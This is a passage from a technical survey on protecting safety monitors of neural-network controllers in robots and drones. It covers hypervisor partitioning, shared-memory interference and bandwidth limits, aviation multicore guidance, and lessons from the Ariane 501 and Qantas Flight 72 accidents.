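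The rover also does its work in a different order from the pendulum. Its safe partition sends the distances to the network, waits for the reply, and only then runs the monitor. A timer limits the wait, but a network that never replies can still delay an emergency stop until the timer expires. Checking whether the distances require a stop before sending them to the network would avoid this delay.

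In 3,000 measured cycles, the whole sequence always finished within the 100-millisecond period. More than 99% of messages between the partitions made the round trip in 10 microseconds or less. Communication through the hypervisor therefore appears to add little delay, but the slowest 1% matters most for a safety bound, and running Linux in the safe partition makes such a bound much harder to establish.

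### An attack that stayed inside the rules

Nesti and colleagues also simulated a cyber-attack. They had written the network's software to accept a multiplier for the network's output, and they set it to 2 over the internet connection. The network could then command up to 2 metres per second.

The rover weaved along the corridor, probably because the network had never driven so fast in training. It entered the outer and middle zones several times, and the safe partition reduced its speed. It reached the end without a collision or a safety stop.

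This experiment tested only the zones, although the team presents it as a test of the hypervisor's isolation as well, while acknowledging that it might not be a proper cyber-attack. The attacker changed a number that the network's partition was allowed to change, and the inflated command reached the safe partition through the permitted channel. The attacker did not try to read the monitor's memory, take over the motors or use up the safe partition's processor time. The rover would have behaved the same way if the two partitions had been separate computers, or two ordinary programs with no protection between them. The red team in the helicopter project did test isolation, by trying to break out of a partition in which it had administrator rights.

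The attack did expose a weak assumption behind the size of the side zones. The corridor is about 2 metres wide, so the team made these zones small to avoid constant stops, reasoning that the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. But that limit is part of the untrusted software, and the attack removed it. One successful run at the higher speed does not show that the side zones are large enough. The safe partition could cap every command at 1 metre per second instead.

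### Two drones with the same division

Nesti and colleagues cite two drones that also run Linux and real-time flight control on one chip. *Supporting AI-powered real-time cyber-physical systems on heterogeneous platforms via hypervisor technology* (Cittadini, Marinoni and colleagues, 2023) describes a quadcopter that uses CLARE and follows moving objects. A neural network on the FPGA finds objects in the camera image, and Linux turns the result into a setpoint, a target for the flight controller. That controller runs in a separate partition under FreeRTOS, another small real-time operating system, and stabilises the drone every 4 milliseconds.

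This is an easier task for a network than balancing a pendulum. Linux processes about 27 images a second, so setpoints normally arrive about 37 milliseconds apart, and the drone stays level between them. The flight partition also uses its own distance sensors to keep the drone away from obstacles, whatever setpoint it receives.

Linux sends two heartbeats so that the flight partition can detect failures. One shows that the operating system is running, and the other shows that the tracking program is still producing setpoints, since the program can freeze while the operating system keeps running. The flight partition checks both every 4 milliseconds and tolerates three checks without an update, so it should detect a failure within 8 to 12 milliseconds. When Cittadini and colleagues injected a fault into Linux while the drone was turning to follow a target, the backup took over after about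 10 milliseconds and held the drone's heading. Without the backup, the drone would have kept spinning. The separate distance check matters because the heartbeats can't be used to detect wrong setpoints from a program that is running normally.

In *FlyOS*, Farrukh and West split a quad-core Intel board between two operating systems. Their real-time system, Quest, uses three cores for flight control, and Linux uses the fourth for a camera application that detects and tracks faces. Their hypervisor, which is less than 4 kilobytes in size, divides the hardware at start-up. Each partition then handles its own devices and interrupts without the hypervisor's involvement.

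However, the hypervisor sets a timer on the flight-control partition, and a standby controller can take over if flight control fails or runs late. This covers failure of the trusted side itself, which a Simplex monitor cannot handle. CLARE can also shut down a misbehaving partition and restore a clean copy, but Nesti and colleagues did not test this. A restored partition would have to start quickly enough to catch a falling rod.

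| | Pendulum | Rover | Object-tracking drone | FlyOS drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system on the safe side | Erika3 | Ubuntu Linux | FreeRTOS | Quest |
| Cores for the safe side and for the other side | 1 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 3 and 1 |
| What the other side sends | Motor command | Speed and turn rate | Setpoint for the flight controller | Target attitude and thrust |
| Fallback | Linear controller | Speed caps, then a stop | Hover in place | Standby flight controller |

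### The untested path through memory

None of the pendulum or rover experiments deliberately loaded the cache and memory controller that the two partitions share, and the networks were too small to create much traffic there. The pendulum network has 769 parameters, which take up about 3 kilobytes at four bytes each and fit easily into a core's private cache. The rover network has about 10,700, or 43 kilobytes. Vision networks can have millions of parameters, and the processor may have to fetch many of them from main memory for every image. Nesti and colleagues leave a full timing analysis with larger networks to future work.

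The drone had a larger network, but its published measurements don't test for the problem either. When Cittadini and colleagues compared image processing with and without the hypervisor, they programmed the FreeRTOS core to generate no memory traffic so that they could isolate the hypervisor's own overhead, which was negligible. They also timed individual tasks, each running alone. Neither measurement shows how much the flight controller slows down when Linux uses the memory heavily.

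To limit such delays, CLARE can reserve part of the shared cache for each partition and restrict how much memory traffic a partition generates. Nesti and colleagues do not say whether they switched either feature on. They cite *Supporting temporal and spatial isolation in a hypervisor for ARM multicore platforms* (2018), in which Modica, Biondi and Buttazzo found both techniques effective with several Linux partitions running benchmarks. But Modica and colleagues used a different hypervisor, XVISOR, on a Raspberry Pi 2, so their results do not show how well CLARE protects a monitor on the Zynq chip.

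A direct test would run memory-intensive programs on the three Linux cores and repeat the pendulum's timing measurements. The pendulum would probably pass, because the 13 microseconds of safe-side work would have to take more than 150 times as long to fill the monitor's 2-millisecond period. The rover has a smaller margin, since its safe partition runs a complete Linux system and has to process LiDAR scans before it can order a stop.

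## Interference through shared memory hardware

Partitions with separate processor cores and memory regions still fetch their data through the same cache, bus and memory chips. If a neural network keeps this hardware busy, the monitor in another partition has to wait. Engineers call this delay interference, and the monitor's switching limit has to allow for it.

Several groups have measured interference on the Zynq UltraScale+, the chip family used for the pendulum and the rover, and on similar Arm processors. They report slowdowns ranging from a few per cent to more than three hundredfold.

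### From the core to the memory bank

Suppose a monitor on one core of a Zynq UltraScale+ needs to read its altitude limit. The request may have to pass through five places:

1. The core's private cache. Each core has 32 kilobytes for data. If the limit is there, the core reads it almost at once, and no other core can delay it.
2. The shared cache. All four cores use a second cache of 1 megabyte. A rival core may have pushed the limit out by loading its own data, so that the request has to continue to main memory. Even if the limit is still there, the request waits if the cache is busy.
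3. The bus. It carries requests from the cache and from devices to the memory controller, and a request waits while other transfers occupy it.
4. The memory controller. It keeps requests in queues and can reorder them to increase total throughput, so a rival's later request may overtake the monitor's. It also sends writes in batches, and a read that arrives during a batch may have to wait for it to end.
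5. The memory bank. A memory chip contains several banks, each a grid of rows and columns. A bank has to copy a row into a buffer before the controller can read from it. If a rival has just opened a different row, the bank must put that row back first.

Memory chips also pause regularly to refresh their contents. According to *LMS-AR* (2026), these effects can together delay a request by orders of magnitude.

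Memory bandwidth is lowest when every request needs a different row of the same bank. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, report that a bank needs 45 to 65 nanoseconds between opening one row and opening the next. This time has hardly changed over several generations of memory because it depends on the electrical properties of the memory cells. In this worst case, a memory with a 60-nanosecond cycle delivers 64 bytes per cycle, or 1,067 megabytes per second.

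Sullivan and colleagues measured a worst-case memory bandwidth of 1,042 megabytes per second on a Jetson AGX Orin, an Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles. Its memory reaches its peak rate of 204,800 megabytes per second only when many of its 256 banks are used at once. Faster memory therefore improves average bandwidth much more than worst-case bandwidth.

Total memory traffic is a poor predictor of interference. Suppose a program requests one item from each of eight banks while other programs send a total of eight requests. If those requests are spread evenly across the banks, the program waits for one extra bank cycle. If they all go to the same bank, seven of the program's items arrive without delay, but the last may take eight extra cycles, and the program cannot continue without it.

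On a Raspberry Pi 5, three other cores made a test program run 88 times slower while writing to memory at less than 440 megabytes per second, under 3% of the memory's peak rate. The test program read through an array twice the size of the shared cache, so most of its requests went to main memory. A monitor that works mainly from its private cache should slow down much less.

### Why a divided cache can still block

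One defence is to reserve part of the shared cache for each partition, so that other partitions cannot evict the monitor's data. But all partitions still share the cache's small internal queues. The miss registers track data requested from main memory, and the writeback buffer holds changed data that has yet to return there. *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2020) explains that when either is full, the cache rejects all further requests until both have free space. The monitor then has to wait even for data in its own part of the cache.

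Bechtel and Yun (2019) found in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore* that interference from three cores of a Raspberry Pi 3 made a program on the fourth run up to 346 times slower, although its data fitted in the shared cache. Dividing the cache between the cores reduced the program's miss rate from about 20% to 0.3% but hardly changed the slowdown.

Competing programs that wrote to memory caused far more delay on this computer than those that only read. Bechtel and Yun therefore suspected that the writeback buffer was responsible, and tested this in a simulator with enough miss registers that they could never fill up. The simulated cache still blocked, but for less time when the writeback buffer was larger. This supports their explanation, although the simulator only approximates the real chip.

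The 346-fold slowdown is for a program written to use the shared cache constantly. On the same computer, the worst slowdown was 81-fold for a set of image-processing benchmarks and 5.4-fold for smaller programs that mostly fitted in the private cache. The Zynq UltraScale+ has the same type of core, the Cortex-A53, but a cache twice as large. The worst slowdown in the two Zynq studies described below was about 2.3-fold, but those studies used different programs, so they do not rule out larger slowdowns on that chip.

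Later work found another bottleneck inside the cache. In *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems*, Sullivan, Manley and colleagues (2024) tested a Raspberry Pi 4, whose shared cache consists of banks that can work in parallel. Even with the cache space divided between the programs, a test program ran up to 8.7 times slower when the other programs used the same bank, but ran at full speed when they used a different one.

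### Delays in the unit that checks devices

The IOMMU, the translation unit that confines devices to their permitted memory, looks up each address a device uses. Its tables are in main memory, so it keeps recent translations in its own small caches, which several devices may share.

In *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention*, Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025) studied these caches on the ZCU104, a development board with a Zynq UltraScale+ chip. The public documentation does not give the size of the cache closest to the devices, so they had a device access more and more memory pages until the cache could no longer hold all the translations, and found that it had 64 entries.

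They then timed a circuit on the chip's FPGA that copied 16 bytes at a time and needed all 64 entries in the cache. A separate virtual machine sent other transfers through the same cache. With the IOMMU off, this traffic increased the circuit's average transfer time from 186 to 195 nanoseconds. With it on, the average rose from 185 to about 273, because the circuit's translations were often no longer in the cache. The worst-case time rose most, by a factor of 1.79, when the circuit ran three times as fast.

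Small transfers lose the most throughput because the IOMMU adds about 100 nanoseconds to each transfer, whatever its size. Throughput fell by 32% for 16-byte transfers, by about 10% for 1-kilobyte transfers and by 2% for 4-kilobyte transfers.

Sensor readings and motor commands are usually small, and a 100-nanosecond delay to one reading makes no difference to a monitor that runs every few milliseconds. The delay could matter if a driver fetches 5,000 readings one at a time, because the delays would add up to half a millisecond. Fetching the readings in larger blocks would avoid most of this.

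Turning off the IOMMU would remove the delay, but also the protection against faulty devices. Costa and colleagues suggest limiting each device's traffic, or assigning memory pages so that devices do not compete for the same entries. They did not test either idea.

### Cache colouring

Engineers can divide a shared cache without special hardware by choosing which memory pages each partition uses. Part of a page's physical address determines where in the cache its data can go, and pages that map to the same places have the same "colour". If the monitor's partition and the network's partition share no colours, neither can push the other's data out of the cache.

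The shared cache on the ZCU104 supports 16 colours. The open-source hypervisor Bao uses only eight, because a finer division would also split each core's private cache.

Costa, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *SP-IMPact*, measured how much colouring helps on this board. They ran benchmark programs under Linux on one core while a second partition accessed memory continuously from the other three. Without colouring, the second partition's writes increased the running time of an image-processing program from 4.37 to 9.83 milliseconds, a slowdown of 2.25 times. The slowdown fell to 1.94 times when Linux had two of the eight colours and to 1.80 times when it had four, which removed a little over a third of the added time.

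Some of the remaining slowdown comes from colouring, which leaves the program less cache. Running alone, the program took 1.45 times as long with two colours and 1.18 times as long with five. The rest probably comes from the bus, the memory and the cache's internal queues, which colouring does not divide.

Colouring also ties a partition's memory to its share of the cache. A partition with two of eight colours can use only a quarter of the memory pages, so a network that needs a lot of memory also needs many colours, which leaves less of the cache for the monitor.

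### Limiting the number of requests

Bandwidth reservation limits how many memory requests a core may send in each period. MemGuard, a Linux module that many later systems imitate, counts these requests with a hardware counter on each core. When the count reaches the core's budget, an interrupt stops the core. A timer restarts it with a new budget at the start of the next period.

Suppose each of three rival cores may send 1,000 requests per millisecond, and each request occupies the memory for 50 nanoseconds. Even if the monitor has to wait for every one of them, the total waiting time in one period is at most

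3 × 1,000 × 50 ns = 150,000 ns = 150 µs.

A task that takes 400 microseconds on its own and starts at the beginning of a period would then finish within 550 microseconds. If it starts in the middle of a period, the rivals could use their whole budget just before the period ends and again just after the next one begins, so the designer should allow for 300 microseconds of waiting. Without a limit, the rivals could keep the memory busy all the time, and this calculation would give no bound.

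The limit on memory requests slows the network. Each request fetches 64 bytes, so reading 10 million one-byte weights from main memory takes 156,250 requests. Three cores sending a combined 3,000 requests per millisecond would need 52 milliseconds. The network could therefore process at most 19 images per second, however quickly the cores did the arithmetic.

The figure of 50 nanoseconds is an assumption, and the real delay can be longer. On a simulated chip, Sullivan and colleagues gave three competing cores a joint budget of 53 megabytes per second, or about 830 requests per millisecond. At 47 nanoseconds each, these requests should delay the protected program by at most 39 microseconds per millisecond, or about 4%. The program ran about 10% slower. The likely reason is that the regulator counted only reads from memory, although the competing cores also wrote changed data back. Counting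 both would roughly double the expected delay, and switching the memory between reading and writing takes more time.

Bechtel and Yun had already shown that it helps to limit memory reads and writes separately. On the Raspberry Pi 3, limiting each competing core's writes to 100 megabytes per second reduced the slowdown from 345 times to 1.34 times, and a limit of 50 reduced it to 1.2 times. Programs that mainly read from memory could keep a much higher limit.

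In *H-MBR*, Oliveira, Costa and colleagues (2025) added bandwidth reservation to Bao, with one budget for each virtual machine instead of each core. They tested it on the ZCU104 with the same image-processing program on one core and a partition that wrote to memory continuously on the other three. The table shows the results for a budget of 100 requests. They separately measured how much processor time the partition lost to the timer.

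| Length of period | Requests allowed per millisecond | Running time of protected program | Processor time the limited partition lost to the timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 µs | 100,000 | 1.78 times normal | 14.3% |
| 10 µs | 10,000 | 1.45 times normal | Under 1% |
| 1,000 µs | 100 | Close to normal | Almost none |

The protected program took 2.3 times as long as normal when the budget was too large to have much effect. The timer runs only on the cores with a limit, so it did not slow the protected program. Oliveira and colleagues report the timer's overhead at a 2-microsecond period as 2% in their results but under 1% in their abstract.

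These tests changed the period and the average request rate together. At a constant average rate, a longer period lets rival programs send a larger budget in one burst, and a monitor that runs for only 13 microseconds could spend all of that time competing with the burst. In their cache study, Sullivan and colleagues describe an earlier software limiter with a 1-millisecond period. Partly because of such bursts, the limiter had to slow the other programs by up to 300 times to keep the protected program within 1.1 times its normal running time.

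### Shorter periods and uncounted requests

*ETM2* (Zuepke, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to shorten the periods. MemGuard typically uses a period of 1 millisecond because its interrupts take up too much processor time when the period is shorter. A later system, MemPol, uses a separate processor to read the counters every few microseconds. The cores being limited don't have to do this work, but a core can exceed its budget between readings.

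Zuepke and colleagues' own system uses the debug tracing circuits in Arm cores. These circuits count memory requests and start new periods without the timer interrupts that MemGuard needs. They interrupt a core only when it has used up its budget, usually within a quarter of a microsecond. The system worked on ten of the fifteen boards they examined, including one with a Zynq UltraScale+, but with a period of 5 microseconds it did not hold cores to limits below about 350 megabytes per second. The worked example limits each core to 64 megabytes per second, so it would need a longer period.

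Using these circuits to protect the monitor's timing also creates a security problem. Manufacturers normally disable access to them in finished products, because software with that access can bypass the protections of the kernel or hypervisor. A designer would have to make sure that only the hypervisor can reach them, or other software could use them to access the monitor's memory.

Any such limit also depends on counting requests correctly. On the Zynq chip's Cortex-A53 cores, the counters matched the actual traffic almost exactly. On the Jetson AGX Orin's newer Cortex-A78 cores, they registered only 1% to 4% of the traffic from prefetch instructions, which load data before a program needs it. A core with a limit of 1,000 requests could send 25,000 if its counter registered only 4% of them. For ordinary reads and writes, the same counters were either correct or too high, so a core would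 reach its limit on time or too early.

*LMS-AR* proposes adjusting each core's budget according to its predicted memory traffic, which should waste less bandwidth than a fixed budget. But bounding the monitor's delay still requires a maximum that the predictions cannot exceed, since a neural network may suddenly need much more data.

Sullivan and colleagues' 2026 design gives each memory bank its own budget. With eight banks, the limited cores can send up to eight times as many requests in total without any one bank having to handle more. In their simulation, ordinary programs on those cores ran 5.74 times faster on average than with a single budget for the whole memory, and the protected program's slowdown stayed between 1.1 and 1.13 times. The circuit would add less than half a per cent to the chip's area, but it cannot be added to an existing chip.

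### Graphics processors and neural accelerators

Designers often run a neural network on a graphics processor, a dedicated neural accelerator or an FPGA instead of the main cores. These devices send their own requests to memory, and the counters on the main cores do not register those requests. The object-tracking drone in the previous section, for example, runs its network on an FPGA.

Suppose the 10-million-weight network moves to an accelerator, processes 30 images a second and reads all its weights for each one. It then sends about 4,700 memory requests per millisecond. At 50 nanoseconds each, these could add 234 microseconds of waiting in every millisecond, on top of the 150 from the three main cores. The limits on the cores would still work as designed, but the bound would be wrong because it omits the accelerator's requests.

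Accelerators therefore need their own limits, usually where they connect to the bus. Some chips have such controls. Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2019 mechanism by Pagani and colleagues that reserves bandwidth for accelerators on FPGAs. The system Oliveira and colleagues built covers only the main cores, and they leave graphics processors, FPGAs and neural accelerators to future work. Zuepke and colleagues write that the bandwidth controls on existing chips vary between manufacturers and often behave unpredictably.

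The 2025 IOMMU tests used an FPGA circuit that copies data, which reaches memory in the same way as an FPGA accelerator. The results suggest that an accelerator reading large blocks of weights would lose little speed in the IOMMU itself. It could still delay other devices by filling the translation cache, and delay the main cores by occupying the memory. The tests used small transfers to keep the load on memory low, so they do not measure the delay to the main cores.

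The 2026 measurements on the Jetson AGX Orin indicate the possible scale of the interference. The Orin's graphics processor shares main memory with its Arm cores, so it depends on the same banks, each of which can deliver only about 1 gigabyte per second in the worst case. Sullivan and colleagues generated the competing traffic with Arm cores, so the delay that a neural network on the graphics processor would cause has not been measured. The Orin is also one of the five boards on which Zuepke and colleagues' limiter does not work, because it lacks the necessary interrupt.

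A monitor may also need the accelerator, for example to process camera images. If the accelerator finishes each job before starting the next, a monitor's 2-millisecond job can wait 30 milliseconds for a network job that has already started, even if the monitor has priority. Splitting the network's job into 5-millisecond pieces and giving the monitor priority would reduce the longest wait to 5 milliseconds, if the software submitting the pieces is trustworthy. It is simpler to run the monitor entirely on the main cores, as Perception Simplex does with its LiDAR detector.

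### What the authorities require of multicore processors

In 2016, a group of software specialists from aviation authorities published CAST-32A, a position paper on multicore processors. EASA turned it into formal guidance, AMC 20-193, in 2022, and the FAA published the closely matching AC 20-193 in 2024. Applicants may propose another way to show compliance, but these documents describe what the authorities expect. The documents apply if at least two cores are active and some of the software or hardware is at level A, B or C.

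The main requirements are as follows:

- The applicant must describe the processor, its settings and the software that runs on each core.
- The applicant must identify the interference channels, meaning the features of the processor through which software on one core can affect software on another, and verify the measures taken against them.
- The software's combined demand for shared resources, such as memory and the bus, must not exceed their capacity.
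- Tests and analysis must show that each program works correctly and has enough time to finish when all the software is running.
- The equipment must detect and contain failures inside the processor, if necessary with a "safety net" outside it.

Interference channels are hard to find when manufacturers do not publish how their chips work. Costa and colleagues had to determine the translation cache's size by experiment, and Sullivan and colleagues had to estimate the Orin's memory timing. They also list interrupt controllers among the shared parts that most interference research has overlooked. An applicant can test only channels that have been identified, so the external safety net is particularly valuable. The separate backup circuit in System-Level Simplex could serve as one because it does not depend on the processor's memory system.

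Under the guidance, the applicant may verify each program and determine its worst-case execution time separately if the platform has "robust partitioning", which has to cover both resources and time. Otherwise, the applicant generally has to test the programs together in their final configuration, except where the design prevents or mitigates the interference. Separate cores and memory regions are not enough for robust partitioning, since all the slowdowns above occurred between programs that had both.

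The type of evidence for the monitor's timing affects whether a developer can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again. If the evidence comes from tests alongside one particular network, a new network that uses memory differently could invalidate it. If the hypervisor limits the network's memory requests, and the monitor meets its deadline even when the network reaches that limit, the same evidence covers every network that runs under the limit.

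## Two accidents in which a fault reached the backup or the protection

Even with protected memory and guaranteed processor time, a backup can fail from the same cause as the component it replaces, and a monitor can intervene when nothing is wrong. A rocket accident in 1996 and an airliner accident in 2008 are well-documented examples. Neither vehicle had a learned controller, and both faults were in conventional software that engineers had reviewed, tested and approved for flight.

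### Ariane 501: a backup with the same software

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. An inertial reference unit measured its attitude and motion, and the main computer used these measurements to swivel the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two such units with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran in parallel so that the main computer could switch to it immediately.

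Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the official inquiry board's report, gives the following sequence, timed from the command to ignite the main engine:

1. At 36.7 seconds, the standby unit tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large, and the unit shut down.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down on the same conversion.
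3. The main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit had sent it a diagnostic pattern, and it treated part of this pattern as flight data.
4. To correct a deviation that had not occurred, the main computer swivelled the nozzles to their limits.
5. At about 39 seconds, the rocket was flying at an angle of more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air. The boosters tore away, which triggered the self-destruct system.

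The number that caused the failure depended on horizontal velocity. It came from a function that aligns the unit before lift-off and has no use in flight. On Ariane 4, the function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could resume without a new alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it so the two rockets would have the same software. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number exceeded a limit it had never reached on Ariane 4.

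The engineers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error. They protected only four, because they wanted to keep the processor's load below 80% and believed the other three could not grow too large.

### What a different backup would have avoided

Ariane 501 was lost to a common-cause failure, in which two supposedly independent components fail for the same reason. A shared cause makes a double failure far more likely than independent faults would. Glare, for example, can upset a car's obstacle and lane detection together. A third identical unit would not have saved Ariane 501, because the same number would have made it fail too.

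The Lions report traces the decision to shut down a faulty unit to a culture in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures. If a chip breaks, it makes sense to switch off that unit and use the other. On Ariane 501, this rule shut down both units, although neither had a hardware fault.

A backup of a different design would probably have kept working. One that used a 32-bit integer could have held numbers up to about 2.1 billion, and a simpler one without the alignment function would never have calculated the number. This supports Sha's preference for a backup that is much simpler than the main controller.

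Giving the backup a different design provides less protection if both designs follow the same wrong requirement. Suppose a second team had written the standby unit's software from the same specification, which left out Ariane 5's trajectory and required the processor to stop after any exception (an error detected while a program runs). The second team might have protected a different set of variables, but it would have had no reason to test them at Ariane 5's velocities, and any exception would still have shut down the unit. *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997) takes a system-engineering view and disputes that poor software engineering was the real cause. The missing trajectory supports this view, because careful coding would not have supplied it.

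The missing trajectory also explains why the tests did not find the fault. The supplier tested the unit beyond the environmental conditions expected on Ariane 5, but never with the rocket's countdown and flight path. Simulations of the complete flight used software models of the units. The project had planned to include the real units but dropped that plan in 1992, partly because it considered them already qualified. After the accident, simulations with the unit's actual software and the flight's actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

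The board recommended switching off the alignment function after lift-off and running only necessary software during flight. It also recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests, running complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible, and reviewing every assumption in the code about the values it receives. It said that, where feasible, an exception should stop only the task in which it occurs, and that sensors should keep sending their best estimates instead of shutting down.

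### Qantas Flight 72: protection against a stall that was not happening

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board when its flight computers abruptly pitched the nose down. They were responding to a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the computers are programmed to lower the nose before that happens.

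The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes, two minutes before the first pitch-down. The unit marked its false air data as valid. Its processor had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another, but investigators could not determine what triggered the fault.

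In the first pitch-down, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below level and the aircraft lost 690 feet. The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but it had no effect for about two seconds. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting without their seat belts fastened.

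### A gap at the end of the filter

For most quantities, the flight computers used the median of the three units' readings, so one wrong value had no effect. Angle of attack was an exception because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same direction, and the median would then also be wrong. The computers therefore used the average of readings 1 and 2, with a filter that worked as follows:

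- The computers compared all three readings with their median 25 times a second. If a reading differed by more than a threshold for over a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- If reading 1 or 2 crossed the threshold even briefly, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- At the end of those 1.2 seconds, they accepted the current average of readings 1 and 2, without comparing it with the median or limiting how far it could jump. After this one sample, they again limited how quickly the average could change.

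A single short spike therefore had no effect. But if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in simulation with this sequence:

| Time from start of first spike | Reading from unit 1 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | Correct | 2.3° |
| 0 s | First spike | 2.3°, held |
| Between the spikes | Correct | 2.3°, held |
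| 1.2 s | 50.6°, second spike | 26° |
| About 1.6 s | Correct again | Falls gradually from 26° |

The 26 degrees is the average of the false 50.6 and the correct 2.3. The limit on the rate of change then slowed the return to the correct value, so the pitch-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds, although the second spike lasted only about 0.4 seconds after the hold ended. Two protective functions responded together. One moved the elevators 4 degrees to prevent a stall, and the other added 6 degrees to counter a tendency to pitch up at high speed.

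Airbus had introduced the 1.2-second hold to deal with a different common-cause fault. On a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 of an A340, which uses the same flight control design, were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected the correct reading from sensor 1. The new algorithm solved that problem but allowed the computers to act on wrong data from a single faulty unit.

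The other computers did not prevent the accident because they used the same algorithm. Each primary flight computer had one channel to calculate commands and another to check them. Different teams had written the software for the two channels, but from the same specification, so both had the same gap. The channels sampled the sensors at slightly different times and so disagreed, which revealed a fault in the first computer, but only after the elevators had moved. Another computer took over the elevators and later carried out the second pitch-down. Using different programs did not protect against an error in their shared requirements, and it might not have done so on Ariane 501 either.

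### A hazard that the safety assessment had named

In its safety assessment, Airbus classed a false pitch-down that the crew could not counteract as hazardous, one level below catastrophic. Under the European guidance, such an event should happen less than once in 10 million flight hours, and Airbus aimed for less than once in a billion. Its analysts identified one way this could happen, in which two air data units gave similar wrong readings at once. They calculated that this was rare enough, but the calculation did not cover the sequence that caused the accident.

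The manufacturer of the air data units had not listed repeated spikes among the units' possible failures. Airbus had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them. The ATSB thinks engineers could probably have found the gap by systematically examining how all types of input affected each mode of the algorithm, especially the transitions between modes. That is a large task for a whole flight control system, but more manageable for one redesigned filter.

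By 2009, A330s and A340s had flown over 28 million hours with only one such accident. The ATSB notes that this rate, about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, was acceptable for a hazardous event. But one event gives only a rough estimate, and at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, above the permitted limit. An uneventful flight is also weak evidence that the filter is sound. The same air data unit had produced spikes for about 30 minutes on a flight in 2006 without causing a pitch-down, presumably because no two spikes had the necessary timing.

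Airbus first told crews to switch off an air data unit that showed the associated fault warning. It then changed the software, as ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes. The new algorithm still averages readings 1 and 2, but no longer has the 1.2-second hold. It also checks whether any reading oscillates and, if so, rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. The ATSB accepted this solution. It also called for research into how engineers and safety analysts evaluate designs, because it had found very little research on the subject.

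The Ariane board's advice that sensors should keep sending their best estimates helps only if the receiving computer can tell which values to trust. The Qantas unit did keep sending data, and some of it was false. On both vehicles, a computer acted on a number that did not measure what it was supposed to represent.

### When the monitor is wrong and the network is right

The proof of the Simplex switching rule assumes that the backup knows the true state of the plant. Take the earlier one-state plant, d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *u*, at rest at *x* = 0 under a learned controller that is working perfectly. If the sensor sticks at 0.9, the monitor switches to the backup, which applies *u* = −1 to push the plant back toward zero. The plant actually moves away from zero:

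*x*(*t*) = 1 − e^*t*.

The plant was in no danger until the monitor intervened. If the sensor recovers after 0.4 seconds, *x* is about −0.49 and the backup can still bring the plant back. After 0.69 seconds, *x* reaches −1 and recovery is impossible.

False activation therefore needs its own entry in the safety assessment, with a severity and an acceptable rate. Auto GCAS's nuisance activations matter partly because they can lead pilots to switch the system off, but on Flight 72 the intervention itself caused the injuries.

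The monitor's benefit shrinks as learned controllers improve. As a rough example, suppose that a network alone would cause one accident in 10,000 hours, that the monitor prevents 99.9% of these accidents, and that false activations cause one accident in a million hours. The total is 1.1 accidents per million hours, compared with 100 without the monitor. Making the network ten times safer lowers the total only to 1.01, because false activations cause nearly all the accidents. If the network alone caused fewer than about one accident in a million hours, the monitor would do more harm than good.

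Waiting to confirm a dangerous reading reduces false activations but gives a bad command more time to act. The A330's designers varied the delay according to the danger. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after the angle had stayed high for two seconds. The filter rejected any unit whose reading was wrong for more than one second, so spikes from one unit could not trigger the protection below that height. A monitor's designers can similarly restrict its authority where a false override would do the most harm, if the real danger develops slowly enough.

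They also need to ask what each wrong input would make the monitor do or miss. For example, a false obstacle could cause a car's safety layer, which may even use data from the learned software, to make an emergency stop in fast traffic.

The monitor's own software needs the same scrutiny. On the Furuta pendulum, the monitor and the backup run in one partition, so an overflow in the monitor that shut down the partition would also stop the backup. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which tasks continue after an exception.

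Ariane 501 also shows why developers cannot always retrain a confined network without verifying the monitor again. A retrained network may take the vehicle to speeds or attitudes that its predecessor never reached, just as Ariane 5 took Ariane 4's software outside its tested range. The old evidence still applies if it covers every state the vehicle can reach under the new network, not just those it reached under the old one.

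### Where the comparison stops

Ariane 501's two units ran the same code to do the same job, whereas a Simplex backup is normally a different and simpler program. The accident is strong evidence against relying on identical copies, but it applies to Simplex only where the learned controller and the backup share something that could be faulty, such as an operating system or a requirement.

Flight 72 had a trained crew. After the second pitch-down, the flight computers switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections, and the captain flew to Learmonth by hand. A monitor on an uncrewed vehicle cannot safely stop intervening when its data looks doubtful, because that would leave the learned controller unconfined. The vehicle would need a backup that can work without that data.

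A monitor on a learned controller may activate falsely more often than the A330's protection did. Airliners normally stay far from a stall, so only a large error in the measured angle of attack triggers the protection. A learned controller trained for performance may operate close to its limits for much of a mission, where a small sensor error is enough to cause an override.
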